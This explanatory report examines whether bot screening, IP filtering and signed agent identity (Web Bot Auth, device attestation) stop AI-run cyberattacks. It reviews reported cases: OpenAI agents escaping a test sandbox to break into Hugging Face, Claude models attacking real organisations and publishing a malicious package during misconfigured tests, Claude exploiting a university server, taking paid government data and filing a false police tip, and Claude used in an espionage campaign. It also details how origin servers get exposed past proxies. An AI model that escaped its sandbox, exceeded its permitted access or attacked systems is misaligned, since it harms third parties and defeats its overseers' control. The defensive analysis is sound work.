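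Bot management could have monitored only 34 to 48 percent of intrusions. If the attacked web servers had anti-bot tools as often as the sites in Zyte's data (19 percent), only about 6 to 9 percent of all intrusions would have encountered one. The true figure could be higher if companies protect their login pages better than their front pages, or lower because an internal business system is less likely than a shop to have such a tool. Even then, the tool may only record the visit without blocking it.

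### When a protected server answers directly

Even a site with a well-configured reverse proxy may go unscreened if an attacker learns the origin's address and connects to it directly.

Some owners expose a server on purpose, because a proxy that decrypts requests can also read passwords. *InviCloak* (2022) examined 100 of the most popular websites and found that 67 used an outside company's content delivery network. Of the 60 that had password logins, 25 exposed the login server's address during login, and 35 sent the passwords through the network. *Quantifying User Password Exposure to Third-Party CDNs* (2023) explains that routing logins around the proxy keeps passwords private but loses the proxy's filtering of malicious requests. A site can therefore screen for bots on its front page but not at its login form.

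More often, a site probably exposes its origin server's address by mistake. Cloudflare warns that public archives keep the addresses a site used before it joined the service, and that a mail service on the same server can reveal the address. *Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN* (2024) found three proxy providers that pointed a customer's domain straight at the origin server after the customer left. Of 4,766 domains, 727 (15 percent) exposed their origin this way. If the owner then moves to another proxy but keeps the same server address, the new proxy is easy to bypass.

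*BreakingWAF Technical Analysis* (2024), by the security company Zafran, looked for such servers at America's 1,000 largest companies. Zafran identified about 140,000 domains behind a proxy and compared the page each proxy returned with the page from a suspected origin. It confirmed 2,028 exposed domains at 135 companies. That is 1.4 percent of the domains but a fifth of the 670 companies whose domains it had mapped, and an attacker may need only one exposed domain. Zafran's higher figure of 8,000 domains dates from before it had checked the matches. Zafran scanned only one port and only IPv4 addresses, so it probably missed many exposed servers.

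Owners can close the gap in several ways, which Cloudflare rates for security:

| Method | How it works | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | The origin connects outward to the proxy and needs no public address | Very secure |
| Client certificate | The origin accepts only connections that present the proxy's certificate | Very secure |
| Secret header | The proxy adds a secret value to each request, and the origin rejects requests without it | Moderately secure |
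| Address allowlist | The origin's firewall accepts only the proxy's address ranges | Moderately secure |

Cloudflare's standard certificate proves only that a request came from its network, so the company recommends that owners who want stricter security upload their own. Checking only that a proxy's header is present is weak, because any client can add one. Ullrich (2025), in *Attempts to Bypass CDNs*, reported that honeypots had begun to receive more requests with such headers, possibly from attackers looking for servers that rely on this check.

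Zafran also sampled 1,000 servers that used a Cloudflare certificate and answered on the public internet. Of these, 780 responded normally, and only 130 returned an error that might mean they required the proxy's certificate. Servers behind a tunnel or a strict allowlist would not have answered the scan, so the sample can't show that most protected sites are exposed.

### What a test range loses by leaving screening out

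Security researchers test AI attackers on simulated networks called ranges. AISI says its ranges had no defensive tools, and those in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* started after a breach, so neither evaluation measured whether an agent would get past bot management. How much this omission matters depends on the route into an organization that the range imitates. The evaluations did not test this, so what follows is inferred from the routes.

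A range that begins with a flaw in a VPN gateway loses little realism by omitting CAPTCHAs and bot scores, since a real gateway would rarely have them. The same is true if it begins with a phished employee's computer. Without these defenses, a range that begins at a public login page may make the attack too easy, particularly if the agent has to guess many passwords and a real site would challenge it or slow it down.

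Suppose an agent takes over a cyber range in 60 percent of its runs. If it enters through a login page, and real screening would stop half of those entries, the realistic success rate is 30 percent. If it enters through a VPN flaw and the gateway accepts connections from anywhere, the rate stays at 60 percent. If the gateway refuses all cloud addresses and the agent has only cloud addresses, the rate falls to zero.

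Address filtering is therefore the omission that matters most for a VPN scenario. Machines in a closed range typically use private addresses, which have no public owner and no history of abuse, so the builder would have to label the attacker's address as a cloud server or a home connection and give the gateway a rule that uses the label. Running the same agent with each label, and with a bot check on and off at any login page, would show how much of its success depends on the lack of screening.

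## What screened or stopped the AI-run attacks on record?

None of the main reports through October 2026 describes a blocklist, bot score or CAPTCHA that kept an AI agent out. When the reports explain a failure, they usually cite login requirements, software settings or limited permissions. Real attacks face whatever screening their targets have, which closed test ranges leave out, but most of the reports don't mention screening. An agent that a firewall turned away would also rarely have become a published case.

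| Case | Where the traffic left from | Screening it met | How far it got | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign, 2025 | Dedicated attack machines, addresses not reported | Not reported | A handful of about 30 targets | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| DeepSeek in the Hermes agent, May 2026 | Not reported | None reported, but most servers did not answer | No break-in by the agent alone | Settings and login requirements |
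| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Mainly a hijacked cloud sandbox | No bot check reported; network protection around code | Administrator access to production systems | Hugging Face's security staff |
| Claude in misconfigured hacking tests, 2026 | Test machines, addresses not reported | A phone number requirement at an email provider | Systems of four organizations | Usually nothing at the target |
| Claude on public websites, reported October 2026 | Not reported | A spam filter | Commands on a university server | Usually nothing at the website |

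### The espionage campaign that Anthropic interrupted

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The human operators picked the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from scanning to exploitation. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work after the operators posed as security-firm employees who were testing defenses.

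Claude ran common scanners, password crackers and similar tools on what Anthropic describes as dedicated penetration testing systems. The report doesn't give the systems' addresses or mention whether their traffic went through proxies. The targets presumably saw those systems' addresses rather than Anthropic's, so blocking Anthropic's network would probably not have helped them.

Claude also controlled a browser to examine the targets' websites, which could have run into a bot check. The report doesn't cover this either. In its example of a break-in, Claude takes one to four hours to go from scanning to a custom exploit, and a person takes two to ten minutes to review and approve it. The example includes no CAPTCHA or refused connection, but it is a simplified outline, not a log.

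Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. The report does not explain why the roughly 25 other targets had no confirmed break-in. An address filter may have protected some, others may have had no flaw that Claude could use, and Anthropic may have intervened before the attackers got to the rest. Claude also hindered the attackers by giving them passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries.

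Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organizations. It could see the whole campaign from the model's side, including peaks of several operations a second. Each target would have seen only its own share of the traffic, which might not have exceeded a request-rate limit. The bans stopped the group from using Claude, but the group could still switch to another model, and Anthropic found signs that it had already handed some of its access to targets' systems to other teams.

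### An agent whose failures are on record

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained an attacker's tools and session logs because the attacker's AI agent started a file server in its home directory when told to start one, which let anyone on the internet read everything there. The attacker, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, was running the language model DeepSeek in Hermes, an open-source program that lets a model execute commands. The attacker sent the agent orders through the messaging app Telegram.

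Together, the attacker and the agent tried to exploit more than 460 targets. Unit 42 found no target that the agent had compromised on its own. A session from May 7, 2026 shows why two of the agent's attempts failed.

The agent began with Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It found 84 Langflow servers through FOFA, a search service for internet-connected machines, and identified one as vulnerable. But the exploit worked only if the server logged visitors in automatically or had a publicly shared workflow, and this one had neither. The agent then compared other products by severity and number of installations and chose n8n, a program for automating routine office work. From there, the number of possible victims shrank quickly:

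| n8n servers in China | Number |
|---|---|
| Listed by FOFA | 25,209 |
| Sampled by the agent | about 100 |
| Contacted to check the version | about 40 |
| Running a vulnerable version | 3 |
| Offering the form that the exploit needed, without a login | 0 |

One of the three vulnerable servers had suitable forms, but they all required a login. By the end of the recovered log, the agent had scanned more than 50 other servers without finding an open form.

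Unit 42 attributes the failures to these settings and login requirements, and considers the margin narrow because servers with weaker settings would have been open to attack. This is convincing for the servers that answered, but most of the 40 didn't answer, and Unit 42 doesn't explain why. FOFA's list may have been out of date, or the servers may have been offline. A firewall that silently drops traffic from certain networks would have looked the same in the agent's log, so address filtering could have protected more servers than the login requirements did.

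Unit 42 mentions no CAPTCHA or access-denied page. Either would have been easier to spot, because the agent would have received it as a response.

The report also doesn't identify the address the agent attacked from. The attacker sent traffic from Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, through a proxy service to hide from the AI companies. The report mentions proxies between the attacker and a target only in a manual attack on a government body in Malaysia, which lasted several days. The attacker added them on later attempts, so the first attempts apparently didn't use them.

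Working by hand, the attacker stole data from three organizations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, an edge device, and ran commands on 11 servers running Marimo, a programming tool. These attacks used different flaws from the agent's, so they don't show that the person was the better hacker. The results also fit the earlier finding that bot checks rarely cover edge devices. The attacker had deleted a file listing the targets of another batch of attacks, so there may be more victims.

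### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, discovered that AI agents had broken into its production systems. The agents had escaped from the test environment of an OpenAI hacking-skills test and were looking for the test's solutions, which they guessed Hugging Face might host. Both companies have published detailed accounts, so the network path of this attack is clearer than in any other case.

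#### Where the traffic came from

The agents' main base was a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, on the cloud platform Modal. Modal said one of its customers had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet, with no login required, according to Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026). Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the sandbox as the control center and exit point for the entire campaign.

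According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents also sent requests through one of OpenAI's own servers and a public screenshot service, and stored stolen credentials in a hijacked account at another company. Neither source mentions residential proxies. The attack apparently came from datacenters, like most of the exploits that GreyNoise's sensors recorded.

Many companies could block traffic from hosting networks without losing many users. Hugging Face, whose customers included OpenAI, could not, because developers routinely download models and datasets to rented servers.

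#### Why the address hardly mattered

The agents also had valid credentials. On July 10, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could upload files. The next day, agents uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing software. When Hugging Face's own servers opened these files, the servers first disclosed secrets and later ran the agents' commands.

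A bot check would have had to block the dataset upload, but Hugging Face expects programs to upload datasets. Checks on the IP address and the account would have shown a cloud server and a registered user.

Once the agents could run commands, the hijacked servers fetched new instructions every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face's website and uploaded the results there. A firewall that checks for connections to suspicious outside addresses would have detected only traffic to the company's own site.

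Neither company mentions a blocklist, bot score or CAPTCHA at Hugging Face. The nearest equivalent in either account is a network-level restriction on access to Hugging Face's code repositories. According to OpenAI, the agents got past it by using stolen credentials to connect the Modal sandbox to Hugging Face's VPN. A filter that admits every machine on a private network depends on the check that decides which machines may join. Tailscale (2026), which makes the VPN software, reports that the agents added 181 machines to the private network with a stolen credential. The agents found no flaw in the software, but Tailscale writes that it should have been able to prevent the intrusion anyway.

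#### How far the agents got

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from the first server to administrative access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together). According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test.

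Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, which took place over four and a half days. That averages fewer than three a minute, though the agents may have worked in bursts. Many actions took place on the Modal sandbox or inside Hugging Face's network, so the public website received even fewer. The agents might never have triggered a rate limit meant for scrapers.

Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, most of the actions failed. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI has published a breakdown of the causes, but OpenAI's report gives one example. An agent that had taken over a server tried to use the server's credentials to list other systems and read their secrets. Hugging Face's systems rejected the requests because the server did not have permission.

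#### What ended it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an internal system with detecting the intrusion. The system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the attack. Staff then fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The agents had spread through the network over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

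Monitoring inside the victim's network worked, but only after the agents had passed all the defenses at its edge. OpenAI did not stop the attack. It noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, and connected the two a day later.

### Claude's attacks during misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models attacked the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the test machines connected. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* covers another incident from January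 2026, in which Claude found a password in a file and used it to gain administrator access to a stranger's machine.

In one run, Claude Mythos 5 met a barrier against mass registration while trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection of Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and getting an address required a phone number. It could not find a free number or raise the money for a paid one. It eventually found a free email provider it could use, opened the account and published the package.

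The phone number requirement made an account harder to get, much as a CAPTCHA does, and it held up a capable model for part of the run. But it protected only the providers that imposed it, and the agent needed just one address from one lenient provider. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had downloaded and run it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems.

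In another incident, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques. If it chose its targets at random, it had about a 1 percent chance of reaching any of GreyNoise's sensors, so a blocklist built from their data would probably not have included the model's IP address. The model stopped by itself when it concluded that the company was real.

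Anthropic doesn't report which IP addresses its test machines used, or whether any of the 9,000 targets refused the connection. Two of the three affected organizations had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

### Unintended actions on public websites

In October 2026, Anthropic also reported less serious cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on public websites during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several of these cases and mentions no CAPTCHA, bot score or IP address block in any of them.

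In one case, a university's public analysis tool returned an error while Claude Mythos Preview was using it, so the model found a flaw in the server and ran its own commands there to finish the calculation. In another, Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a file that a local government's property map sends to visitors' browsers, and used them to get data that the government normally charges for. Claude queried the data server directly, so a bot check on the map's page would have helped only if that server had one too.

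The Philadelphia police screened out one of Claude's submissions, a false tip about an unsolved homicide that Claude Haiku 4.5 entered in a form on the department's website on July 18. The department says the tip was marked as spam and never reached its crime center. Search Engine Journal doesn't report whether the wording or signs of automation triggered the filter, so it is unclear whether this counts as a bot check.

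The filter worked, but for more than two months nobody knew that it had caught an AI model. The case became public only because Anthropic found the submission in its own records on September 28, whereas an attacker would have had no reason to report it.

### What honeypots add

Honeypots can record attackers who would never appear in a company's incident report. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran an early honeypot to detect AI agents, an SSH server with hidden instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary script would ignore. The server also measured how quickly each visitor responded, since a language model usually answers faster than a person can type.

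In a trial of about three months, Palisade recorded about 8.1 million attacks and only eight possible AI agents, or about one per million. That rate is a useful baseline from before the cases described here, but a poor estimate of how common such agents are now. The trial also missed any agent that ignored the bait, and any that used a language model to write an ordinary script and then ran it without the model.

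By 2026, the security company Zenity was reporting attack agents that ran through hijacked AI servers. The attacker's program asks a language model on the hijacked server what to do next, then does it. Anthropic ended GTG-1002's attack by banning accounts, but no AI company can do that when the model runs on a hijacked server. Blocking that server's address may not help the target either, because the attacker can run the commands from a different machine, and the target sees only that machine's address.

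Both kinds of honeypot provide limited evidence about screening. An SSH honeypot lets attackers in on purpose, so it can't show how many a normal firewall would have refused. A honeypot that imitates an AI server records the attacker's conversation with the model, so it would show that the target refused a connection or request only if the attacker's program passed the error message back to the model.

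### Why blocked agents rarely become cases

When a firewall drops a connection, it records at most an address, a time and the rule that applied. The entry for an AI agent looks like thousands of others. The company has no reason to investigate because it wasn't harmed, and if it did investigate, it couldn't easily tell that a language model was involved.

None of the published cases came to light through a refused connection. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 through activity on its own service, and acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. Unit 42 depended on a mistake by the attacker. Hugging Face investigated because the agents had already broken in, and it did not know which model they used until OpenAI came forward.

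The effect on the record can be large. Suppose that one in 100 attacks that get past a filter leads to a published report, compared with one in 10,000 of those that a filter stops. If filters stop a share *b* of all attacks, the share of published cases in which a filter stopped the attack is

0.0001*b* / (0.0001*b* + 0.01(1 − *b*))

| Attacks that filters really stop | Published cases in which a filter stopped the attack | Chance that ten cases include no such case |
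|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 50% | 1% | 91% |
| 90% | 8% | 42% |

The reporting rates are invented, but they show how little one can learn from a short list of cases. Even if filters stopped nine out of ten attacks by AI agents, a list of ten cases with no blocked agents would be unsurprising.

Successful attacks can go unreported too. The organizations that Claude attacked during Anthropic's tests would probably never have known if Anthropic had not checked its records. An attacker who runs an open model on a private server keeps those records private, so outsiders depend on the victim to notice. The record of known attacks therefore omits many that were blocked at the edge of a network and an unknown number that succeeded unnoticed.

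The few cases with a known source address don't show whether IP blocking generally stops AI-run attacks. A blocklist could have stopped the AI-run PaperCut campaign, which came from an address GreyNoise already knew, but Hugging Face could hardly have blocked datacenter addresses.

An agent's own log is better evidence than a case report because it includes the attempts that failed. Anthropic and OpenAI have such logs for their models' attacks and could count how often a target returned a CAPTCHA, refused access, required a login or did not answer, but they have not published a count. A target's failure to answer would still be ambiguous, as it was for most of the n8n servers, unless somebody retried the connection from a different kind of IP address.

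## Can signed identity separate welcome agents from hostile ones?

Many AI agents that visit a company's website are shopping or booking for its customers, so blocking all automation turns buyers away. Signed identity lets an agent's operator prove which service sent a request, so the site can admit the agents it wants. This does little against attackers, who can leave their requests unsigned or sign them under a new name, so the site still has to recognize hostile automation by other means.

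### Customers who send software

Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* reports that 68 percent of 2,026 American adults polled by the fraud-prevention company SEON in November 2026 used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggests tasks such as finding flights and checking whether a restaurant has a table, but warns that some websites will block the browser.

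Companies disagree about whether to let these agents in. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) reports that Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse in September 2026, when Muse had about 5 million downloads, and that JPMorgan Chase barred outside agents from customer accounts in October. Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports that United Airlines announced a block in November after unintended purchases and misuse of its frequent-flyer program. Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts but holds the customers responsible.

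A ban may not keep agents out, because a customer can give an agent their password and one-time code, and the login then looks ordinary to the site. If an order goes wrong, the site has a record of the customer but not of the agent.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for signing HTTP requests from automated visitors. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. An agent's operator creates two linked keys, a private one to sign requests and a public one that anyone can use to check the signatures.

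1. The operator publishes the public key in a file at a fixed location on its own domain.
2. The agent adds three headers to each request: the signature, a list of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the key file.
3. The site, or the reverse proxy in front of it, fetches the key file and keeps a copy for later requests.
4. The site or proxy checks the signature. The result is "verified", "invalid" or, if it could not get the key, "unverified".
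5. The site applies its own policy. It can allow, slow down or block a signer, just as it can an IP address.

Willison, a software developer and blogger, captured the headers of a request that ChatGPT Agent sent in August 2025. The headers included a signature and pointed to a key file on chatgpt.com. The signature covered the site's domain, the page and the type of request, and it expired after one hour. Someone who intercepted the request could have resent it within that hour, unless the site checked for duplicates, but could not have used the signature on another page.

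The draft's weaker minimum lets a signature cover only the domain, so it works on every page of the site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026).

Because the signature does not depend on the IP address, a site can use it to distinguish two customers who rent servers from the same cloud company, which it can't do with IP reputation. A welcome agent therefore need not be penalized for its datacenter address. However, the protocol covers only HTTP, so it doesn't help with SSH or other non-HTTP services.

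### Who signs and who checks

Cloudflare proposed the protocol in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group that October. The group adopted the draft on September 1, 2026, so Web Bot Auth is not yet a finished standard, but several large companies already use it:

- **OpenAI** has withdrawn ChatGPT Agent, according to its help page *ChatGPT agent*. The successor, ChatGPT Work, has a cloud browser that also signs its requests as chatgpt.com.
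- **Google** signs some requests from Google-Agent, which browses on users' behalf. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises site owners to keep checking IP addresses as well.
- **Amazon** signs the browser traffic of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for companies that run agents.
- **Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel** check ChatGPT's signatures automatically, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*.

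A valid signature doesn't guarantee that an agent will be let in. OpenAI acknowledges that site owners decide whether to allow its cloud browser, and those who use Akamai or Cloudflare may have to add a rule to do so.

### Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity

Without signatures, even a company that sees a large share of web traffic can have trouble proving who sent a request. In August 2025, Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity was still getting their content after they blocked its two declared bots.

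Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, used robots.txt to tell all bots to stay away, and blocked the declared bots. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and got detailed answers about their content. In the same test, ChatGPT's bot read robots.txt and stopped.

Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from a declared Perplexity bot. It counted another 3 to 6 million from a client that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. Cloudflare used machine learning and network evidence to attribute this traffic to Perplexity, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

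Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken Browserbase's traffic for Perplexity's. Browserbase rents out cloud browsers, and Perplexity said it used the service for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that a program fetching a page to answer a user's question acts for that user and should not count as a crawler.

The test with new domains is good evidence that Perplexity obtained content from sites that had refused it, since hardly anyone else knew the sites existed. It is much weaker evidence for the 3 to 6 million daily requests, because outsiders can't check how Cloudflare attributed them. If Browserbase had signed its traffic, Cloudflare and Perplexity could at least have agreed on which requests came from Browserbase's browsers. They might still have disagreed about which customer was responsible for those requests, and a company trying to get around a block would have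 had no reason to sign.

Signatures also would not have settled whether robots.txt applies when a user asks for a page. Cloudflare praised OpenAI for obeying robots.txt, whereas Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent* reports that Google does not apply it to Google-Agent because a user triggers each visit.

### Vouching for the device

Web Bot Auth identifies the service behind an agent. Device attestation vouches instead for the phone or computer that sends a request. Apple introduced a version for websites in 2022, called Private Access Tokens, partly to spare its customers CAPTCHAs:

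1. A website asks the visitor's device for a token from an issuer the website trusts, such as Cloudflare.
2. The device uses a key stored in its hardware to prove to Apple that it is genuine. Apple also checks that the account on the device is in good standing.
3. Apple forwards a scrambled token request to the issuer, which signs it without seeing the finished token.
4. The device unscrambles the token and gives it to the website, which checks the issuer's signature.

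Apple doesn't learn which website asked for the token, and the issuer doesn't learn which device the token is for. The issuer never sees the finished token, so it can't work with the website to trace it to a visitor.

Google's Play Integrity does a similar job for Android apps. An app requests a verdict from Google and sends it to the app's own server, which uses it to check whether the app is unmodified and the device is genuine. The verdict does not name the user, but Google knows which app asked for it.

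| Method | Who vouches | What the site or app learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The agent's operator | Which service signed the request | Who gave the agent its instructions, or why |
| Private Access Tokens | Apple, through an issuer | The visitor has a genuine Apple device | Which device or person it is |
| Play Integrity | Google | The app and device are genuine | Who the user is |

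None of these methods shows that a person is present. An agent that operates the browser on a genuine Mac can get the same tokens as the Mac's owner.

Attestation would still raise the cost of bulk abuse, since Apple can limit how many tokens each device receives. If a used phone costs $100 and gets 100 tokens a day for a year, each token costs about a quarter of a cent, similar to the price of a solved CAPTCHA. That may deter a spammer, but it matters less to an intruder, who may need only one token.

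### What a missing signature reveals

An attacker's agent can leave its requests unsigned. It can also sign them, because anyone can register a domain and publish a key there. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing stops an operator from abandoning one identity and creating another, and that a valid signature doesn't show that an agent is harmless. Browserbase nevertheless advertises Web Bot Auth as a way to assert the "good intentions" of its customers' agents. A site would be safer treating an unfamiliar signer like any other unknown visitor.

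A site can't refuse every unsigned request either, because people's browsers don't sign theirs. It has to find the automated visitors among them, using the same bot scores and fingerprints as before. Suppose a shop gets 98,000 visits from people, 1,500 from customers' agents and 500 from hostile agents. Its detector catches 70 percent of agents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of people:

| Visits | Nobody signs | Customers' agents sign |
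|---|---|---|
| People blocked | 98 | 98 |
| Customers' agents blocked | 1,050 | 0 |
| Hostile agents blocked | 350 | 350 |
| Hostile agents admitted | 150 | 150 |

Signatures save the shop 1,050 customer visits but don't stop any more hostile agents. They can help security indirectly. If the shop had switched off its detector to avoid blocking customers' agents, it could now switch the detector back on and block 350 hostile visits.

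How well signed identity separates welcome agents from hostile ones depends on how many unsigned agents the detector recognizes. Cloudflare reported that its bot management had scored all of Perplexity's undeclared crawling as automated, but it could count only the crawling it had recognized. At a group of publishers, Akamai detected eight times as much activity from web scrapers as from AI bots. The publishers' strict robots.txt rules may explain part of the difference, because such rules mainly turn away bots that obey them.

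Agents that work inside a customer's own browser are the hardest to recognize. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent* that a service may be unable to distinguish them from the customer. He advises services to limit risky actions whoever performs them, for example with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo the result.

### A trusted agent with a dishonest user

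A signature identifies ChatGPT but not the person giving it instructions. Akamai warns that scalpers could use a trusted shopping agent to buy up products under many accounts during a sale. OpenAI's cloud browser asks the user to confirm a purchase, which protects the user from the agent but doesn't protect the shop from a hostile user.

To explain the problem, Cloudflare imagines an assistant, Ezra, who runs errands for four clients. If a bank notices one client guessing passwords through Ezra, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. One remedy is to send the site a scrambled code for each user's account. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that sites can now use such a code to act against one account behind a shared agent.

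In November 2026, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, a digital identity company, proposed Trusted Agent Delegation, which would combine several levels of user identification with a record of past behavior. The companies were still forming a working group when they announced it.

Other proposals limit what an agent may do. Meta and Sierra published a draft protocol in October that ties a login session to a particular agent. Descope sells software that supports the protocol and lets a shop allow an agent to place orders but not change payment details. Such limits would contain an agent that exceeds its instructions and reduce the damage if somebody hijacked it.

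### Objections to identity requirements

An agent that uses the same key everywhere lets websites track its user, according to Indicio, a company that sells digital credentials. Meunier and Major answer that a key should represent a company or a role, not a person, and that agents wanting anonymity should not use the protocol. Their answer works for ChatGPT, whose users share its keys, but not for an agent that one household runs under its own domain. Account codes could also allow tracking unless each site receives a different one.

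In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, a way for websites to request attestation of a visitor's browser and device. Mozilla, Brave and Vivaldi, the makers of competing browsers, objected that sites could use it to shut out browsers or operating systems that the attesting company did not approve. The proposal's supporters suggested withholding attestation on a small share of visits so that sites could not require it. Google dropped the plan that November.

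Supporters of Private Access Tokens point out that visitors without a token can still solve a CAPTCHA, but this works only as long as sites keep offering one. Sites have less reason to do so now that software solves so many CAPTCHAs.

**Open access.** A student's research crawler or a small web archive might lose access because no site owner has heard of it. Supporters of signed identity reply that anyone with a domain can publish a key without asking permission, but a site may still refuse a crawler it can identify. Cloudflare requires operators to register before it counts their signed traffic as verified, and its directory of bots and agents has just over 800 entries.

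Signed identity can make a few companies gatekeepers. Cloudflare employs one of the draft's two authors, runs the directory, checks signatures for its customers and sells the product that blocks everyone else. Apple and Google decide which devices count as genuine. Indicio warns that a company running a central list of approved agents could see every booking they make and charge for each check.

Supporters of Web Bot Auth say that the specification is public and that any site can check signatures itself. SeatGeek, a ticket seller, built its own check for ChatGPT's signatures, though its engineers list several mistakes that are easy to make, such as including a URL's query string in the path. A site that checks signatures itself still has to decide which signers to trust, and most owners will probably accept their provider's list.
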